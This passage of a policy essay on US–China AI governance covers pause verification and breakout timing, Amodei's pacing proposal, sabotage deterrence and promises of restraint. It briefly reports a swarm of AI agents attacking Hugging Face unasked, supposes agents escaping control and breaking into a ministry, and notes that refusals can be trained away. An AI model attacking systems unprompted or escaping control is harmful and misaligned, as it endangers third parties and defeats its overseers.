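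Detection also has to come early enough to allow a response, and Gan calculates that the time available shrinks during a pause. He assumes that both countries keep adding chips while they refrain from training, with compute doubling every six months. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, although the gap between them had not changed.

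A shorter warning requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. In Gan's example, this happens when the warning falls below 6.9 months, almost 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, still far short of the five years in Plan A. If the cost doubles, the agreement is never worthwhile.

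Gan's dates depend on invented payoffs and his assumption about compute, so they are not a forecast. The mechanism is more general, in that every chip a country adds during a pause makes a later breakout faster. The MIRI draft addresses this by limiting chip production and banning the design of better chips. If compute stopped growing, the warning time in Gan's model would stop shrinking.

Removing a lead also makes breakout harder to deter. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Under a ceiling, the two countries end up equal, so whichever cheats is ahead from the first day. A full freeze gives the leader some warning, because a cheating follower has to close the gap first, but it gives the follower none if the leader cheats. The follower would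 therefore want a ceiling and the leader a freeze.

A state could also break out openly. The draft allows any member to withdraw after 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision, and it could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mention North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. The United States or China could likewise ignore the notice period, expel the inspectors and use the data centres in its own territory. With a million H100-equivalents, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 12 days once the chips had fast connections again.

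Scher and colleagues respond to critics who think this is too risky. They agree that destroying the chips and closing the factories might extend the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more, but they want people to be able to keep using existing AI safely. They are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would stop "rogue states". That addresses the worry about smaller countries better than the worry about the two founders. They expect that an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would delay things only until the next-closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

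The founders mention stronger measures that the draft leaves out. Each country could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's large clusters. New chips could need regular licences from several governments, or the two countries could put their most important data centres in third countries. Any of these would make suddenly leaving the treaty much less useful. But a country whose hospitals, factories and army relied on AI would be giving its main rival the means to shut them down, and might reasonably fear that more than a secret training run.

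## Restraint without a treaty

The MIRI draft would impose no limits until two rival governments admitted each other's inspectors. Other proposals could start with one side acting alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to slow their AI development, but by no more than their lead over China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to stop a rival's bid for dominance by sabotaging it. Patell and Guest look for ways a leader could keep its lead and still convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival.

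| Proposal | Who has to act | What happens to the lead in models |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Developers and governments in democracies | The leader uses up part of it and tries to slow its rivals |
| Threat of sabotage | The leader's rivals | It stops growing where rivals would attack |
| Restraint in use | The leader's government | Nothing, but the leader gives up one use of it |

### Slowing down by no more than the lead

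In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he rejected calls for a pause in 2023 because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so extra time would have achieved little. He changed his mind this year for two reasons. He thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about this summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

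He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

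Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. They could help guard against a domestic power grab as well as safety risks, because company leaders planning to use a secret model against their own government would have outsiders in the building. But the evaluators' independence is open to question. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. It also argues that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors.

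In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would limit pacing for the same reason, arguing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

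Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, but the average American lead that Epoch AI measured was only seven months. With that lead, if American laboratories delayed by a year and Chinese laboratories kept to their existing schedule, the Chinese laboratories would reach the critical level five months before the Americans.

But Chinese laboratories might not keep to that schedule. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how they train on American models' answers, copy methods that American laboratories have already proved, and buy similar training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not do this. A leader that slows down gives its followers less to copy, as in Gan's model.

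A thirteen-month lead would be long enough for a one-year delay but not a two-year one. The lead would be that long only if the Americans could stop the copying altogether, which nobody expects. They could probably slow down by some months and stay ahead, but the longest slowdown Amodei wants would require a longer lead or Chinese cooperation.

Much also depends on what the companies slow down. ChinaTalk considers two designs:

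- **Limits on inputs**, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. These cost the United States part of its lead, though probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before and China is short of chips.
- **Longer testing before release**, while development continues inside the company. Chinese laboratories then wait longer for new models to learn from, so the real gap would probably hold and might widen.

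The second design does not reduce the chance that a leader gains a decisive advantage, and might increase it. If a company held each model back for an extra six months but used it for its own research, the best public models would trail the best private ones by up to six months more. Countries that rely on downloaded models would fall further behind and could not tell by how much. Limits on AI-run research, in contrast, would restrict the process that could turn a lead of months into a much larger gap.

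Amodei wants to keep the lead large while the Americans slow down. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the main American advantage is in compute rather than in this lead. He estimates that America has nine times as much AI compute as China, and expects that to matter more as AI improves, since chips can run more AI researchers and more AI workers across the economy and the armed forces. Even if American companies gave up two thirds of their compute, they would still have three times as much as their Chinese rivals.

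Parrack's argument makes pacing look safer for Washington but should reassure Beijing much less. Pacing would reduce the US lead in models, which followers already erode within months, but not its ninefold advantage in chips, which they cannot download. The United States could also use those chips to resume at full speed whenever it chose.

### How far ahead is far enough

Amodei's proposal asks the United States to use up some of its lead and also to keep that lead as large as possible. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the country would need before it started pacing its AI development. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from their policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) likewise recommended ways to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

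If nobody names a sufficient lead, she argues, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to slow down. Benchmarks have consistently shown Chinese models behind for the past year, yet people keep describing China as catching up or about to win. She thinks they are reacting to advantages that matter little at the frontier:

- **Talent.** Prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.
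- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States. Industry uses almost two thirds of it, and spare power cannot replace missing chips.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so both countries' laboratories train mostly on the same Western internet. The data that now matters most is specialised material for refining models, and China's industry for producing it is young.

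She also lists commercial success, use of open models and the spread of AI through the economy, areas where China may do well without leading at the frontier. Her argument is less complete here. Those strengths would not help China overtake American models during a slowdown, but in Sytsma's model wider use can raise a country's income and eventually improve its technology. An American official may be right to worry about China's factories but wrong to resist pacing because of them.

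The fear that regulation would let China win also predates any measured gap between language models. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. President Trump has since expressed the same fear in his remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

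Amodei's rule implies an answer to Qian's question. If the purpose of the lead is to allow a slowdown, the lead must last as long as the slowdown, so a twelve-month delay needs a twelve-month lead. Officials could set that target and slow down once they reached it. If the purpose is to ensure that China can never dominate the United States, they cannot set a target, because the size of a decisive lead is unknown. Qian's evidence suggests that many people in Washington have the second purpose in mind.

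### Whether a short lead is worth protecting

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that a government that gives up safety rules to gain a few months will therefore soon lose that gain but bear the risks permanently.

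Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to set out the reasoning he opposes. The table gives one country's payoffs in arbitrary units, and only their order matters.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 | 2 |

Racing gives each country a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. If a lead fades within months, as Abiri claims, racing alone is worth less than 4. Once it falls below 3, holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back, and the two countries mainly need to reassure each other. Holding back alone would also be worth more than the 0 in the table. If it were worth more than 2, holding back would be best even against a rival that raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent certain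 to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and think that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

The 9% and 2% figures do not fully support this argument, because a gap in scores can close while the lag in time remains. If research accelerates, the same lag could be worth far more than it was in 2024. Abiri's case against giving up safety for a temporary lead is strong at today's pace, but it is weaker against someone who expects a lead of months to become permanent, since that person might replace the 4 with 400.

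Short leads also weaken Amodei's argument. If the American advantage will soon disappear whatever Washington does, the United States loses little by slowing down, but it also has little time to do so before someone else reaches the same capabilities without American safeguards.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other. The idea assumes that a state which believes a rival is about to gain control over it will try to stop that rival. It could spy on the project, corrupt the training run through a covert cyberattack, damage the data centre's power supply or cooling, or, as a last resort, bomb it. If every government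 expects this response, none has much reason to try to gain such control.

The three think the AI powers are already in this position, because a large data centre is easy to damage. They want governments to make the stand-off more stable by agreeing on what each level of sabotage would mean, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see enough to know that a project is harmless. They also oppose a crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, because rivals would notice it and try to wreck it. The argument is striking from Wang because in January of the same year, Transformer reports, he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

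An important difference from nuclear deterrence is that a country hoping to sabotage an AI project has reason to attack early, on incomplete evidence. It has to act before the project succeeds, because afterwards the weights will exist in many copies and the winner may be able to block any response. A country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can wait, because it can absorb an attack and then decide what to do.

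Detection is the central problem for restraint without a treaty. A rival would have to distinguish a project that might give its owner dominance from a company preparing its next product. Power lines and satellite images can reveal a new data centre, but not whether the AI running in an old one has begun to double the speed of research. Outsiders know what Anthropic's unreleased models contributed to its research mainly from METR's redacted report. A government that relied on what it could see might miss a real attempt at dominance or attack a harmless project.

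A company also cannot easily prove that it is working only for itself. Patell and Guest describe how Chinese military researchers took the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. Beijing could likewise see a commercial training run as a government project.

Concealing sabotage weakens it as a deterrent. If the owner mistakes a corrupted training run for a fault, it won't retaliate, but it won't be deterred either and will start again. Stuxnet did little more than delay Iran's uranium enrichment. An attack that everyone can recognise sends a warning, but it also gives a nuclear power a reason to hit back, so a threat to bomb American or Chinese data centres is hard to believe. Researchers disagree widely about how likely states are to attack anyway. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and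 Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war over AI as a catastrophic risk, and think it especially plausible if a leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate its adversaries.

The threat of sabotage is also weakest against the country most likely to lead. The United States has nine times China's compute, so it could move its most important work after losing one site, while China would lose a larger share of its capacity with each site damaged. Protecting laboratories against theft, as Amodei wants, would also weaken deterrence by making them harder for a rival to observe and sabotage.

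Finally, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn, AI progress may eventually no longer depend on large data centres. If efficiency triples every year, the rate the MIRI drafters cite, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, perhaps too few for a rival to find. Like caps on training compute, sabotage threats would then delay a decisive lead for some years without ruling it out.

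Public models could make states less tempted to sabotage rivals' AI projects, since a state that can download a model close to the frontier has less to fear from a rival's lead. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states, and no state can do that once the weights are online. Ending publication for that reason would also remove some of the reassurance that weaker states get from public models.

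### Keeping the lead and promising not to use it

Patell and Guest consider the case where a leader does pull ahead. They use "trampling" for its adversaries' worst fear, that the leader will use its advantage to end their existence as independent states. They argue that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by making trampling less believable. They present this as serving American security, not as a favour to rivals, and ask only that others weigh it against the alternatives.

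A government can make such a promise in two ways. It can send a costly signal, which uses expense or penalties to reveal what the government wants or to change what it would gain by breaking its word. Or it can give a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of trampling, so the government's wishes no longer matter.

There are four kinds of costly signals, and some work better than others. To see why, let G be what an aggressive government would gain by dominating its rivals.

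| Kind of signal | Example | Aggressive government's gain from breaking its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost S, paid now whatever happens | Spending on research to make AI obey rules | G |
| Instalment cost S, paid later whatever happens | Paying to keep such research going | G |
| Tying hands, with a penalty C for breaking the promise | A public pledge, at the price of reputation | G − C |
| Reducible cost D, paid now and returned for good behaviour | Assets held by a third party | G − D |

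The sunk and instalment costs don't affect the government's choice, because it pays S whether or not it dominates its rivals. A peaceful government might pay to show good faith, but an aggressive one would pay too, since it has more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is strong enough to dominate. Only a penalty or deposit larger than G would deter it.

Two problems weaken even these. One, which Patell and Guest call the power shift, is that a promise made today has to hold after AI has made the leader far stronger, when G may be enormous and C may have shrunk. A country that no longer needs its allies or trading partners can tolerate their anger, and a $100 billion deposit matters little to a country whose economy has grown many times over. The atomic monopoly didn't test this because the United States had too few bombs for G to be large.

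The other problem is the type shift, a change in what the government wants. Elections replace leaders, so Beijing might believe an American president completely and still fear the next one. Leaders may also become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Nobody in government has ever held that much power, so an adversary cannot tell from a leader's record how they would use it.

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems if anyone could build one. A developer could leave out the abilities that would help to trample another state, or train the model to refuse such requests. Patell and Guest see several difficulties:

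- Users regularly get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone holding the weights can cheaply train refusals away.
- Rivals would have to verify the models they know about and also make sure that no secret ones exist.
- AI that only helps with general research could still lead to inventions that someone else turns into weapons.
- A model that helps to build its successor would have to pass on the guarantee, and each later generation would have to do the same.

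The first of these is serious for a state that holds its own copy of a model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also showed that Washington would rather change suppliers than accept two restrictions on use. A refusal built into one company's model would therefore not reassure Beijing much.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining weaker measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could insist on being told about secret weapons programmes that the Secretary of Defense can now exempt from normal reporting. It could also demand a say before any first strike, but the law would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a surprise attack by AI-designed drones might meet neither condition.

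Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas come closer to a guarantee of restraint. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked a rival. The chips would act as a deposit that never needs to be returned, because the United States could keep using them. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or set important assets to lock or destroy themselves if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

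Complete reassurance may be unnecessary, because a rival has several reasons for doubt. It may not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is close to one, or whether it would use it to trample anyone. Suppose it gives each a 50% chance, taking the earlier ones as true. The overall risk is then 12.5%. If American promises cut the last figure to 20%, the risk falls to 5%. A rival willing to start a war at 10% would then hold back. (The percentages are invented.)

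The same calculation is less reassuring about sabotage. A covert cyberattack is a far less drastic step than a war, so a rival might consider one worthwhile at a risk of 2%. Restraint could therefore remove a rival's reason to bomb a data centre but not its reason to corrupt the systems running inside it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) hold that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them, though Patell and Guest criticise them for ignoring the possibility of building trust.

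The length of the lead also matters, because a promise of restraint has to hold only until the rival catches up or finds some other protection. If developers keep publishing models four to six months behind the frontier, the dangerous period may be short, provided those models would protect the rival. Export controls lengthen that period by worsening the follower's chip shortage. Using them to make a slowdown possible, as Amodei proposes, would therefore make an American promise of restraint harder to believe.

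### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither limits what anyone may train. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), reported that the next exchange was due by November. The results since the summit have been modest. In his November essay, Amodei applauded the incident hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but he still described coordination with China as something for the United States to pursue.

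The hotline could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for an American attack or for the start of the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. Washington could quickly call to say that the agents had escaped control. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe this, because a government hiding a real attack would make the same call.

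IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington also use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways for the two countries to verify each other's compliance. That would be a start on the third of Amodei's steps. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

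Amodei's essay may have made that harder. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it authoritarian and a grave danger. He suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. But the Soviet Union had built an arsenal comparable to the American one before those talks, whereas China would enter this dialogue with about a ninth of America's AI compute and with the American side committed to keeping it that way.
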